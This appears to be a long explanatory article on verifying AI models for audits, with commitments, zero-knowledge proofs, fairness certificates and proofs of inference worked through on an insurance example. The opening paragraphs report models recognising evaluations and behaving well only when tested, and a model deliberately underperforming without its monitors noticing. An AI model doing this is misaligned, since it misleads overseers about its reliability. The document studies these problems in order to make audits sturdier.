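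A model may recognise a test and still behave as it normally would, so the 41.1% is not the share of Apollo's tests that gave a wrong result. Suppose, as a bad case, that a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and that it recognises 41.1% of tests at random. Then 30,000 clean tests give only as much evidence as about 17,700 tests that the model doesn't recognise, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1.7 in 10,000. If the model instead recognises exactly the tests that would have exposed a failure, the 30,000 clean tests give no evidence about its failure rate.

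Auditors can reduce the problem by making tests more like ordinary work. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 tasks based on how its staff use its coding tool, and the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI warned in its report that observing no failures does not prove a model is reliable, and that readers should consider this result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. When testers pushed Astra to underperform deliberately, it could do so without its monitors detecting it.

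The most direct remedy is to monitor the model in real use. OpenAI now monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever customers have it use tools. This avoids the artificial test, but OpenAI runs the monitor and holds its records, so an outside auditor would again depend on figures supplied by the company.

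## How commitments and zero-knowledge proofs work

An auditor who depends on the insurer's own figures could ask for a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The insurer must first use a commitment to fix which model the proof is about.

### Fixing the hidden model

A commitment is a short value that the insurer publishes to tie itself to one model. The simplest kind uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short code. The widely used SHA-256 turns "hello" into a 64-character code beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its code, or to find two files with the same code.

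To commit to its model, the insurer picks a long random number, attaches it to the file of weights, and publishes the hash of the two together. It keeps the weights and the random number secret. If a court later orders the insurer to "open" the commitment, the insurer reveals both, and anyone can hash them again and compare the result with the published hash.

A commitment has to be hiding, meaning the published value reveals nothing about the contents. The random number matters most when the contents have few possible values. If the insurer committed to a single decision by hashing only the word "approve" or "deny", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched.

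The commitment also has to be binding, so that the insurer can't later open it as a different model. To do that, the insurer would need two files with the same SHA-256 code, and finding them by trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. According to Thaler's textbook *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2023), the whole Bitcoin network computed about 2⁶⁴ hashes a second in 2022. At that rate the search would take more than 500 billion years.

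Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, compare a commitment to a sealed document that a third party keeps safe. They also point out that a commitment alone can't stop the insurer from committing to something irrelevant, such as a holiday photograph, or from losing the random number needed to open it. An overseer would then know that the insurer had misbehaved, but not what it had been hiding. A zero-knowledge proof lets the auditor check the contents without opening the commitment.

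### What the proof guarantees

The prover, here the insurer, makes a proof, and the verifier, here the auditor, checks it. Both know the statement being proved, but only the prover knows the witness, the secret information that makes the statement true. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "77 is the product of two prime numbers", for which the witness is 7 and 11. A public checking program would test that both numbers are prime and that their product is 77. In an ordinary proof the prover hands over 7 and 11, but in a zero-knowledge proof it convinces the verifier that it has two numbers that would pass, without revealing them.

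That sounds impossible, so Bamberger and colleagues adapt a story by the mathematician Ron Aharoni to explain it. A man boasts that he can tell at a glance how many needles are on a pine tree. To test him without asking for the total, his friend lets him look at the tree, then pulls off a handful of needles out of his sight and asks how many she took. He looks again, subtracts, and answers. She checks his answer by counting the needles in her hand.

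If the man has the ability, he always passes, a property called completeness. If he doesn't, he has to guess. Suppose her handful is equally likely to contain any number of needles from 1 to 100. He then has a 1% chance of fooling her once, and a one-in-a-million chance of fooling her three times in a row. Soundness means that someone without the ability is unlikely to pass, and she can make the test as sound as she likes by repeating it. The exchange is also zero-knowledge, because he tells her only a number she could have counted herself, so she never learns how many needles are on the tree.

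Cryptographers define zero knowledge in much the same way. A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier could have produced everything it sees without the prover's help. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, require this to hold even if the verifier breaks the rules. In one exchange they describe, the verifier is supposed to ask only questions whose answers it already knows. A verifier that follows this rule learns nothing new, but one that breaks it, for example by asking about the number 42, may get an answer it had no practical way to work out.

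Proofs about commitments need a slightly stronger form of soundness, which cryptographers call knowledge soundness. The insurer has to prove that it actually has an accurate model matching the commitment, not just that one exists. There are far more possible files than SHA-256 codes, so almost any published code probably matches some accurate model, even if nobody could ever find it. "A model matching this commitment makes few errors" would therefore be true of nearly every commitment, including one made from a photograph.

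### Checking a calculation without repeating it

An auditor could check the insurer's arithmetic by doing all of it again, but a random test can be much cheaper. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Let each row of A describe one insurance case with two numbers, let B contain four of the model's weights, and let C be the results the insurer reports:

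A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

Each entry of C combines a row of A with a column of B. The 19, for example, is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7. To check that C = AB, the auditor picks two random numbers, say r = (2, 3), and multiplies B by r to get (28, 38). Multiplying A by (28, 38) gives (104, 236), and multiplying C by r gives the same result, so C passes. If the insurer had reported 51 instead of 50, Cr would be (104, 239), and the check would fail.

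For grids this small, the check takes 12 multiplications, more than the eight needed to calculate AB. But the usual method of multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³ multiplications, while the check takes 3*n*². For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, that is 69 billion multiplications compared with 50 million. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published the check in 1977.

An error can go undetected if the random numbers happen to cancel it. For example, the change from 50 to 51 would have gone undetected if the second number in r had been 0. In general, once the auditor has picked all the other numbers, at most one value of the last number can hide a given error. So if the auditor picks each number from *p* possibilities, the chance of missing an error is at most 1 in *p*, and *p* can be extremely large.

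The insurer must not know r before it fixes C. If it knew that r would be (2, 3), it could replace the second row of C with (46, 48). Both numbers are wrong, but 46 × 2 + 48 × 3 is still 236. Proof systems therefore make the prover commit to its results before it learns the random numbers, which cryptographers call challenges.

### Adding secrecy

Whoever runs the matrix check has to see all three matrices, including the weights. The insurer can hide them by committing to each number separately and letting the auditor run the check on the commitments.

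This needs a kind of commitment that supports arithmetic. In the scheme Thaler uses, the commitment to a number *m* with random value ρ is g^*m* · h^ρ, where g and h are fixed and public. The calculation uses a number system where nobody can feasibly work back from a power to its exponent. Multiplying two commitments adds their exponents, so multiplying a commitment to 5 by a commitment to 6 gives a commitment to 11. The auditor can also cube a commitment to 5 to get a commitment to 15, without needing to see the 5.

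Suppose the auditor knows the case data in A but the insurer has only committed to the numbers in B and C. Calculating A(Br) − Cr only requires adding hidden numbers and multiplying them by public ones. The auditor can therefore combine the insurer's commitments into commitments to the two differences, and the insurer opens only those. If C is right, both contain 0. If the insurer had put 51 in C, the second would contain 236 − 239 = −3, and the insurer could not open it as 0.

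Deeper in the network, the inputs to each layer are also hidden, so the insurer has to prove that one hidden number is the product of two others. To prove something about a hidden number *m*, the insurer first commits to a random number *b*, which will mask *m*. The auditor replies with a random challenge *e*, and the insurer reveals *b* + *em*, which the auditor can check against the two commitments. The sum reveals nothing about *m*, because for every possible *m*, some value of *b* would give the same sum. But an insurer that could answer two different challenges with the same *b* must know *m*, since subtracting one answer from the other cancels *b*.

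Thaler notes that a proof built this way grows with the number of hidden multiplications, which makes it far too long for a large network. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that most proof systems for large models instead use a method called sumcheck. Sumcheck works here because every entry in a matrix product is a sum.

Suppose the insurer has committed to the list 3, 5, 2, 7 and claims that it adds up to 17. The insurer says that the first half adds up to 8 and the second half to 9, and the auditor checks that 8 + 9 = 17. The auditor then sends a random challenge, say 4. Both sides use it to fold the list in half, pairing numbers by their position in each half and replacing each pair with the first number plus 4 times the second minus the first. The 3 and 2 become 3 + 4 × (2 − 3) = −1, and the 5 and 7 become 5 + 4 × (7 − 5) = 13. The new list should add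 up to 8 + 4 × (9 − 8) = 12, and it does. They use a second challenge, say 3, to fold −1 and 13 into 41 in the same way. The insurer then proves that folding the committed list with 4 and 3 gives 41.

If the insurer had claimed a total of 18, it would have had to lie about one half, for example by giving 8 and 10. The new list would then have to add up to 16, so the insurer would have to lie again, and its final number would not match the one the committed list produces. The lie goes undetected only if a challenge happens to be the one value at which the false and true answers agree. Each round halves the list, so a list of about a million numbers needs only 20 rounds. The auditor handles a few numbers in each round and never sees the list. A further random mask keeps the final number from revealing anything about the data.

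A short proof does not necessarily keep its inputs secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) warns that people in the cryptocurrency industry often label proofs "ZK" (zero-knowledge) when they are merely short. An insurer that buys proof software labeled "ZK" should check that it hides the model's weights.

### Turning a neural network into arithmetic

Proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime *p*, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*. Neural networks use decimals, which must first be converted. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives a typical conversion rule, which is to multiply each decimal by a fixed public scale, round down, and represent a negative number −*k* by *p* − *k*.

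With a scale of 100 and *p* = 10,007, the weight 0.27 becomes 27, and −0.25 becomes 10,007 − 25, or 9,982. Dividing their product by *p* leaves a remainder of 9,332, which represents 9,332 − 10,007, or −675. Both original numbers were multiplied by 100, so we divide −675 by 10,000 to get −0.0675, the product of 0.27 and −0.25.

The insurer then has to return the result to the original scale by dividing by 100 and rounding down, which gives −7. It proves this by showing that −675 = 100 × (−7) + 25 and that the remainder, 25, is between 0 and 99. Without the limit on the remainder, the insurer could claim that the answer was 12, with a remainder of −1,875. The prime also has to be large enough that no calculation wraps around by accident. Xia and colleagues report that real systems use primes of 31 to 64 bits or of about 256 bits.

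Because of the rounding, the proof is about a slightly different model from the original. An insurance case that narrowly misses the threshold in the original might pass in the rounded version. The cleanest solution is for the insurer to use the rounded model for its customers too.

Between matrix multiplications, a network applies non-linear functions. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) explains that writing such functions as additions and multiplications can make them the part of a proof that takes the most computation. Proof systems use a public table instead. For ReLU, the table contains pairs such as (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the insurer proves that each hidden input and output appear together in some row, without revealing which one. A table covering every 16-bit number has 65,536 rows.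 *Certified but Private* (2026) uses the same method to prove that numbers lie within a range, which the rounding step requires.

The remaining arithmetic counts the model's errors. It assigns each of the auditor's cases a 1 if the model's decision is wrong and a 0 if it is right, then adds these up. To show that the model made at most 25 errors on 500 cases, the insurer proves that 25 minus the hidden total is between 0 and 25.

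### Letting anyone check the proof later

So far the auditor has had to send the challenges, because the insurer must not be able to predict them. In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to do this without the auditor. The insurer calculates each challenge itself by hashing everything it has sent up to that point. It can't choose a convenient challenge, because changing any earlier message changes the hash. The result is a single file that a regulator, a court or a policyholder can check years later by recalculating the same hashes.

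The hash also has to cover the statement being proved, including the audit cases and the error limit. Thaler warns that otherwise a cheating prover who fails to prove one false statement can change whatever the hash leaves out until the proof passes.

Without a live auditor, a dishonest insurer can try again in private as often as it likes. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of success. Against a live auditor, a billion attempts at one per second would take more than 30 years and still almost certainly fail. On its own computers, the insurer could make 2⁶⁰ attempts. Thaler reports that in 2020 nearly 2⁶⁴ evaluations of an older hash function cost about $45,000. The usual recommendation is therefore that forging such a proof should take at least 2¹⁰⁰ or 2¹²⁸ steps.

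The mathematical guarantee behind this method assumes the hash function is perfectly random, but no real hash function is. Thaler considers it plausible that commonly used ones are close enough for the guarantee to hold, but nobody has proved this for the short proofs that AI audits would need.

### What the insurer would prove

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, set out the general form of such a statement, also with an insurance company as their example. Suppose the auditor supplies 500 cases, each with a description *x* and a correct decision *y*. In words, the insurer proves that "the model behind this commitment errs on at most 5% of these cases". In full, it proves that it knows a model *M* and a random value ρ such that:

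1. Commit(*M*; ρ) equals the published commitment, and
2. the number of cases in which *M*(*x*) differs from *y*, divided by 500, is at most 0.05.

| The auditor sees | The insurer keeps hidden |
|---|---|
| The commitment | The weights and the random value |
| The 500 cases and their correct decisions | The model's decision on each case |
| The 5% limit | The exact number of errors |
| The program that checks the statement | Every intermediate result |

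The checking program has to describe the calculation, so the auditor normally learns how many layers the network has and how large they are. Someone also has to confirm that the program matches the claim. If the program counted only wrongful approvals as errors, the insurer could produce a valid proof while wrongly denying half its policyholders.

A valid proof would answer the question of whether the insurer computed this figure correctly. It would leave a good deal open:

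- The proof covers only these 500 cases. If they are a random sample and the model got 25 wrong, its error rate on all cases could still be nearly 7%, at the usual 95% confidence. If the insurer saw the cases before it committed to the model, even that estimate is unreliable.
- It takes the "correct" decisions as given, along with any prejudice in them.
- Showing that customers get the same model takes a further proof for each decision, linked to the same commitment.
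- Nothing in the statement concerns how the insurer trained the model, or whether it treats groups A and B alike.

The statement being proved can also reveal information, even when the proof is zero-knowledge. An auditor who could demand a proof about one case at a time would learn the model's decision on each case, which amounts to black-box access. The insurer therefore has a legitimate interest in which statements it has to prove, and how many.

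### From theory to algorithmic accountability

Goldwasser and colleagues first presented zero-knowledge proofs in 1985, with examples from number theory. A year later, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that, if secure encryption exists, any statement with an ordinary proof that a computer can check quickly also has a zero-knowledge proof. That includes the insurer's statement, but for decades the result had little practical use. Thaler says that direct implementations of the early theory of checkable computation would have taken trillions of years, even for very short calculations. Methods improved enormously during the 2010s.

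Kroll and colleagues brought these tools to the debate about automated decisions in 2017. They argued against having companies and government agencies simply publish their source code. Publication can expose private data or help people game the system, and it doesn't show that the published rule decided any particular case. When Bamberger and colleagues searched the legal literature a few years later, they found only one other work that discussed zero-knowledge proofs in any depth, a student's article on privileged documents in lawsuits.

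Under Kroll and colleagues' proposal, the decision-maker publishes separate commitments to the rule, the facts of the case and the outcome for each decision, then proves that applying the rule to the facts gives the outcome. If the insurer used the same commitment to its rule every time, policyholders could verify that it had judged them all by one rule, without seeing the rule or each other's files. A court hearing a dispute could order the insurer to open the commitments, and the court could then check whether the rule was lawful. Kroll and colleagues also sketched how the US State Department could use such tools in its diversity visa lottery, so applicants could check that officials had not interfered with the draw.

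They called this goal procedural regularity, meaning that the decision-maker announces a set of rules and applies them consistently. They made clear that this doesn't make the rules good. Scaramuzza and colleagues similarly view a proof in an AI audit as evidence about a well-defined calculation, and the auditor still has to decide whether the system complies with the law.

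## Proving accuracy and fairness without showing the model

A provider can prove a claim about a hidden model in three main ways. It can run the model on an audit set inside the proof, calculate a limit on unfairness from the model's weights, or certify the model once and let the auditor check a sample of its real decisions later. Each method starts with a commitment to the model.

| Method | Inputs besides the hidden model | What the proof establishes | What the auditor learns |
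|---|---|---|---|
| Audit set | Test cases, with the correct decisions if the claim is about accuracy | The error rate or approval gap on those cases is within a limit | That the model passed, and the network's layout |
| Weights and summary data | The average and spread of each input for each group | A limit on the gap between the groups' average scores | The limit, and the network's layout |
| Live decisions | The provider's own calibration data, then customers' real cases | The approval gap among real customers is within a limit, and the certified model made nearly all the decisions | That the model passed, its approximate size, and how many customers were in each group |

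### Running the audit set inside the proof

The first method is the one in the insurer's 500-case example. For a fairness claim, the provider counts approvals in each group instead of errors, and proves that the two groups' approval rates differ by no more than the limit. This test, demographic parity, requires knowing which group each policyholder belongs to, but not which decisions were correct.

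Proofs take longer as the number of cases and the size of the model grow. *FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) timed this method on a laptop. Proving a small three-layer network's decisions on a standard dataset of 45,222 people took 40 seconds, and checking the proof took 1.4 seconds. For a model with 42.5 million parameters (weights), the paper cites an estimate of 6,227 days for a million decisions, or about nine minutes each. At that rate, proving the decisions for an audit set of 10,000 cases would take about two months.

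### Calculating a limit from the weights

FairZK, Zhang, Dong and colleagues' system, checks a model's fairness without running it on any cases. For each input feature, it needs the difference between the two groups' averages and the largest distance between anyone's value and their own group's average. These public figures could come from official statistics, or a third party could prove them from a private dataset.

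The calculation is simplest for logistic regression, a model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Raising the total by 1 raises the score by at most 0.25. If *w* is an input's weight, δ the difference between the groups' averages and Δ the furthest distance from an average, the gap between the groups' average scores is at most

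0.25 × |sum of *w*δ| + 0.5 × (sum of |*w*|Δ)

The first term covers the difference between typical members of the different groups. The second allows for people who are unlike the average member of their group.

Suppose the insurer's model has two inputs, with weights of 0.8 and 0.4. The group averages differ by 0.1 on the first input and 0.05 on the second, and nobody's value is more than 0.5 from their group's average. The first term is 0.25 × (0.08 + 0.02) = 0.025, and the second is 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.3. The limit is their sum, 0.325, and almost all of it comes from the second term, which allows for unusual people.

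For a neural network, FairZK repeats the calculation layer by layer. At each layer it uses the spectral norm of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Calculating this inside a proof would be slow, so the provider calculates it outside the proof and proves only that the answer is right. This let FairZK produce a proof for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds on a single laptop core. The proof was 1,175 MB and took 16 seconds to check.

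The allowances multiply from layer to layer. A gap between average scores can't exceed 1, so a limit above 1 gives no information about how fair a model is. The limits that Zhang and colleagues report for 18 models are all above 1. The highest is 2,022, for a network whose real approval gap was 0.087.

The researchers suggest using the limit as a score for comparing models of the same design. They trained three versions of each of six models, and a lower score always went with a smaller real gap. But they had made the fairer versions partly by shrinking the terms in the formula, so this is weak evidence that the score would work on models trained in other ways.

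A provider could also lower FairZK's limit without making its model any fairer. Suppose the insurer approves everyone who scores above 0.5. If it divides all the weights in its logistic regression by 100, every score moves closer to 0.5 but none crosses it. Every decision stays the same, but the limit falls from 0.325 to 0.00325. The limit applies to the gap between average scores, which can be very different from the gap between approval rates when the provider uses a cut-off.

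### How rounding can make a certificate false

Some proofs based on the weights certify individual fairness for one person at a time, meaning that the model would treat similar people similarly whatever group they belonged to. FairProof, an early system of this kind, took about four minutes per person for a network with only 130 parameters. According to *Certified but Private*, its proving time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

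The methods behind these certificates usually assume exact decimals, but the proofs use rounded numbers. *Azkaban* (Das, Ng and colleagues, September 2026) pointed out that this can make a certificate unsound, meaning that a valid proof certifies something false. Suppose the insurer has to prove that no change of group could raise a policyholder's risk score to 1, the level at which the model denies the case. The highest possible score is 3 × 0.335, or 1.005, so the statement is false. A proof that rounds down to two decimal places calculates 3 × 0.33, or 0.99, and certifies the statement anyway.

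The fix is to carry a lower and an upper limit for every number through the network, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The upper limit in the example is then 3 × 0.34, or 1.02, and the insurer doesn't get its certificate. It also wouldn't get one if the highest score were 3 × 0.332, or 0.996, because 0.332 rounds up to 0.34 too. Rounding this way therefore rejects some true claims, though keeping more decimal places would make this happen less often.

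Azkaban does this interval arithmetic inside the proof. Das and colleagues report that it is up to 100 times faster than the best earlier system for individual fairness and can handle much larger models, including the convolutional networks often used for images. PANDA, the system described in *Certified but Private*, is faster still and produces much smaller proofs, but its protection against rounding errors has been tested in experiments, not proved as Azkaban's has.

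Rounding also causes problems without cryptography. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) mentions that a checking tool certified networks with hidden triggers as robust because its arithmetic differed from theirs. When one existing tool allowed for rounding, it lost most of its certificates on three of the five networks tested.

### Certifying once, then checking live decisions

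Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, use real customers' cases to check that a certified model stays fair. For the insurer, the process would have three stages:

1. **Certification.** The insurer commits to its model and a set of calibration cases. It picks a cut-off score for each group that brings the approval rates close together, then proves that the gap on those cases is within the limit.
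2. **Service.** The policyholder and the insurer each sign a record of what they sent, which later shows who cheated if the records disagree. The policyholder's software also sends the auditor a hash of the case and the decision.
3. **Audit.** The insurer commits to all its recorded cases and decisions and proves that the overall gap is within the limit. The auditor then picks the same number of cases at random from each group. For these, the insurer proves that the certified model made the decision and that the record matches the policyholder's hash.

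Suppose the insurer wants the audit to show a gap two percentage points smaller than the real one. It must shift at least one group's approval rate by a percentage point, which means falsifying at least 1% of that group's records. The chance that 300 random checks in the group all miss the false records is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, if the insurer shifts the gap by ε and the auditor checks ν cases per group, the insurer's chance of escaping detection is at most (1 − ε/2)^ν. With the 3,800 checks per group that Franzese and colleagues used, that chance is about 5 in a billion even if the insurer shifts the gap by just one percentage point.

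The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many customers the insurer has. Certification took between 10 seconds and three minutes in the researchers' tests on logistic regression, and each customer's query took about a quarter of a second. The audit, with 7,600 checks, took around 83 minutes, most of it spent matching records to hashes. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of 115 days for a model with 42.5 million parameters.

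OATH assumes that customers are real and honest about their details, and that nobody colludes. Otherwise, an insurer could look fairer than it is by inventing policyholders in group B and approving them all. The insurer also needs to know everyone's group, which many companies don't record. Using a different cut-off for each group may be illegal, as it is for hiring tests under US law when the groups are defined by race or sex.

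The certificate from the first stage is weak evidence by itself, because the insurer may choose the calibration cases. The live checks make up for this, but only after policyholders have received their decisions.

### How a model can pass at 99% and fail on fresh cases

An audit set has a similar weakness if the provider sees it before committing to a model. In July, Luck and colleagues reported that they had exploited this weakness by training decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple tests. One tree was more than 99% accurate on the audit set but less than 30% accurate on new cases from the same population. Its provider could have produced a valid proof of its accuracy on the audit set.

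A provider who knows the audit cases can prepare a model that decides them correctly and behaves differently everywhere else. The commitment doesn't prevent this, because it only guarantees that customers get the same model that passed the audit. Proving that the provider followed the stated training procedure doesn't help either, because the provider manipulated the training data and then followed the procedure. Two standard statistical tests that compared the training data with the audit set failed to expose the manipulation.

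The same approach worked for fairness. On three datasets, the researchers trained models with almost no gap between men and women on the audit set and a gap close to 100 points on fresh cases. The evidence for neural networks is weaker. On employment data, their networks averaged 88.8% accuracy on the audit set and 69.8% on fresh cases, but a network with 88.8% would have failed the insurer's 95% test.

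Luck and colleagues say that a provider can benefit even if it knows only part of the audit set. The larger that part, the more errors it can hide. If the insurer knows half the cases and gets them all right, it can get 10% of the others wrong and still have an error rate of 5% on the audit. Its true error rate is then about 10%. If it knows 90% of the cases, its true error rate can be about 50% with the same audit result.

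Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and judged six to be at least partly vulnerable. In three of these, the provider chooses the data behind the certificate, and one of the three doesn't use cryptographic proofs. The other three don't specify when the provider sees the audit set, but suggest using public datasets, which any provider could study in advance. The three resistant schemes were OATH, FairProof and one in which the provider has to commit before the tester reveals the cases. The researchers argue that a proof about one audit set guarantees less than an auditor needs, but they don't claim to have broken any scheme's cryptography.

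### Committing first and drawing the cases afterwards

Their remedy is to do things in a fixed order:

1. The provider commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws *n* fresh cases at random from the population and sends them to the provider with the correct decisions.
3. The provider proves that the committed model's error rate on these cases is at most *t* + *d*.

Here *t* is the claimed limit on the error rate and *d* is a tolerance. Without *d*, a model whose true error rate was exactly *t* would fail about half the time by chance.

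Let *p* be the model's true error rate and *X* the number of errors it makes on the *n* cases. Because the provider fixed the model first, each case independently has probability *p* of an error. In 1963, Wassily Hoeffding bounded the probability that the observed rate, *X*/*n*, exceeds *p* by *d* or more, using an argument much like the one about the auditor's bets.

For any positive number *s*, the quantity exp(*s*(*X* − *np*)) grows quickly when the model makes more errors than expected. Each case multiplies it by exp(*s*(1 − *p*)) if the model is wrong and by exp(−*sp*) if it is right. Hoeffding showed that this factor averages at most exp(*s*²/8), whatever *p* is. The cases are independent, so the average of the whole quantity is at most exp(*ns*²/8).

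If the observed rate is too high by *d* or more, the quantity is at least exp(*snd*). A quantity that is never negative can reach *k* times its average at most one time in *k*, so the chance of this is at most

exp(*ns*²/8 − *snd*)

This bound is smallest when *s* = 4*d*, which gives exp(−2*nd*²). The same argument applies when the observed rate is too low, so the chance of an error of *d* or more in either direction is at most 2 exp(−2*nd*²).

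A model whose true error rate is at most *t* fails only if its observed rate is more than *d* above its true rate. A model whose true error rate is above *t* + 2*d* passes only if its observed rate is more than *d* below its true rate. Both outcomes are equally unlikely, so a model that passes almost certainly has a true error rate of at most *t* + 2*d*. Models with true error rates between *t* and *t* + 2*d* may pass or fail. The table applies this to the insurer's claim of at most 5% errors.

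| Fresh cases | Tolerance | Errors allowed | True error rate if it passes | Chance of a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 points | 700 (7%) | At most 9% | Below 0.001 |
| 40,000 | 1 point | 2,400 (6%) | At most 7% | Below 0.001 |

In both rows 2*nd*² is 8, so 2 exp(−2*nd*²) is about 0.0007. Halving the tolerance requires four times as many cases. With 10,000 cases, testing a claim of 95% accuracy guarantees only 91% accuracy. To guarantee 95%, the auditor would have to set *t* at 1% and allow no more than 300 errors.

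For a small model, labeling the cases is likely to cost more than the cryptography. If a panel of adjusters needs half an hour to agree on the right decision in each case, 10,000 cases take 5,000 hours. Hoeffding's bound is conservative, though, because it also covers error rates near 50%, where error counts vary most. A sharper bound for low error rates reduces the number of cases in the first row of the table to about 2,650.

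The provider sees the cases during the audit, so the auditor can't safely use them again on a new model. Instead of gathering fresh data each time, Luck and colleagues mention that the auditor could check customers' live cases continuously or use secure multiparty computation, which lets the provider and auditor run the test on their combined data without either seeing the other's. Even with fresh cases, the auditor should limit how often a provider can try again. If the insurer submitted 100 bad models one after another, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 7%.

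Proving fairness takes much more data than proving accuracy, because both groups' approval rates are uncertain. The provider passes if the observed gap is at most *t* + 2*d*, and a pass guarantees a true gap of at most *t* + 4*d*. The chance of a wrong result is at most 4 exp(−2*nd*²), where *n* is now the number of cases in the smaller group. Suppose the insurer claims a gap of at most two points. With 10,000 cases in the smaller group and a tolerance *d* of two points, a pass guarantees only that the gap is within ten points. Guaranteeing a gap within four points, with a chance of error below 0.001, would take about 166,000 cases from each group, though the cases would not need labels.

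### Changing populations and competing kinds of fairness

The guarantee applies to the population from which the auditor drew the cases. Suppose the insurer's model gets 2% of easy cases wrong and 14% of hard ones. If three-quarters of cases are easy, its error rate is 5%. After a season of floods, half of the cases might be hard, and the error rate would be 8%, even though the insurer was still using the certified model and the proof was still valid. An auditor could watch the mix of incoming cases and order a new audit when it shifts, without waiting for evidence that errors have increased.

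An error rate also counts every mistake equally, so wrongly refusing to pay for a destroyed house counts the same as wrongly refusing to pay for a broken phone. The provider could instead prove a limit on the total error, with each mistake weighted by the amount of money at stake, but the auditor has to ask for this.

Different definitions of fairness can require different decisions. Suppose again that 80% of group A's cases and 90% of group B's deserve payment. A model that decided every case correctly would approve the two groups at rates ten points apart, so it would fail a demographic parity test that allows a two-point gap. To pass, the insurer would have to make wrong decisions whose rates in the two groups add up to at least eight points. For example, it could wrongly deny payment in 8% of all group B's cases, which is 4% of cases overall if the groups are the same size. The insurer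 could then prove both 95% accuracy and near-equal approval rates, but four of the five percentage points of error it is allowed would be deliberate.

Equal opportunity, another common definition, compares approval rates only among the cases that deserve payment. The perfectly accurate model has no gap by this measure. OATH can work with either definition, and with two others, so the regulator has to choose. Equal opportunity also brings back the cost of labelling, because someone has to work out which denied cases deserved payment.

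## Proving which model produced an answer

A commitment fixes which model passed the audit, but it does not show that the same model answers customers. OATH showed this for small scoring models by proving that a sample of their decisions came from the audited model. The insurer's chatbot runs on a language model with billions of weights, so proving even one of its answers takes much more computation.

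An auditor who wants stronger evidence than output-only tests provide has three options. The insurer can supply a cryptographic proof that the committed model produced the answer (a proof of inference). A chip can sign a statement about the software it was running (an attestation). Or someone the auditor trusts can run the model again and compare the results. All three need the insurer's cooperation.

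### Proofs of inference, from hours to seconds

Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that zkLLM, a system from 2024, could prove a single run of a model with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. With ZKTorch, an open-source compiler from 2025, developers don't have to design a new proof for every type of network. It breaks a network into basic operations, proves each with a method that suits it and merges the proofs.

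In November 2025, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) described a system for a version of the DeepSeek model whose proofs stay the same size however large the calculation. It gets there by proving that earlier proofs were valid. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, report checking times of 1 to 3.7 seconds. When they spread the work over several machines, they could prove 1,855 tokens a minute, or about 31 a second. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

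The largest advance so far is FlashProve, an open-source prototype that Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced it in November. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, the 400-billion-parameter model whose leaderboard entry had differed from its public release. Before FlashProve, only VerInf had proved that model's output. The comparison below draws on 孙 (2026), *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese account of FlashProve's technical report.

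| | VerInf | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One DGX Spark, a desktop machine | One H100 data-centre chip and 24 processor cores |
| Time to prove about 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours | 58 seconds alone, or 9 seconds each in a batch of 24 |
| Size of the proof | 93.6 GB | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check it | 17.7 hours on 20 cores | 17 seconds on 24 threads |

An H100 is much faster than a DGX Spark, so the difference in proving time is partly due to hardware. Proof size doesn't depend on the chip, though, and FlashProve's proof is about 5,000 times smaller.

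### How FlashProve works and why it is faster

The provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. It encodes them with a Reed–Solomon code, the type of error-correcting code that lets a scratched CD play. The code spreads each weight across the whole encoding, so if the encoding is twice as long as the original data, changing even one weight changes at least half the encoded values. 100 random checks would then have at most a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of missing the change.

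The provider then hashes the encoded values, hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until only one hash is left. Publishing that last hash commits the provider to every encoded value. To reveal any one of a million values later and prove that it hasn't changed, the provider needs to supply only 20 other hashes. Each revealed value could leak a little about the weights, so FlashProve hides the weights with random values. The supply of random values is limited, so one commitment lasts for about 16 million requests.

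Much of the speed comes from the model's design. Llama 4 Maverick is a "mixture of experts". Some of its layers contain 128 alternative blocks of weights, and a small router picks one for each token. Each token therefore uses only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters, and FlashProve does work only for those. It also has to prove that the router picked the right block, without revealing which one. A model that uses all its weights for every token would not get this speedup.

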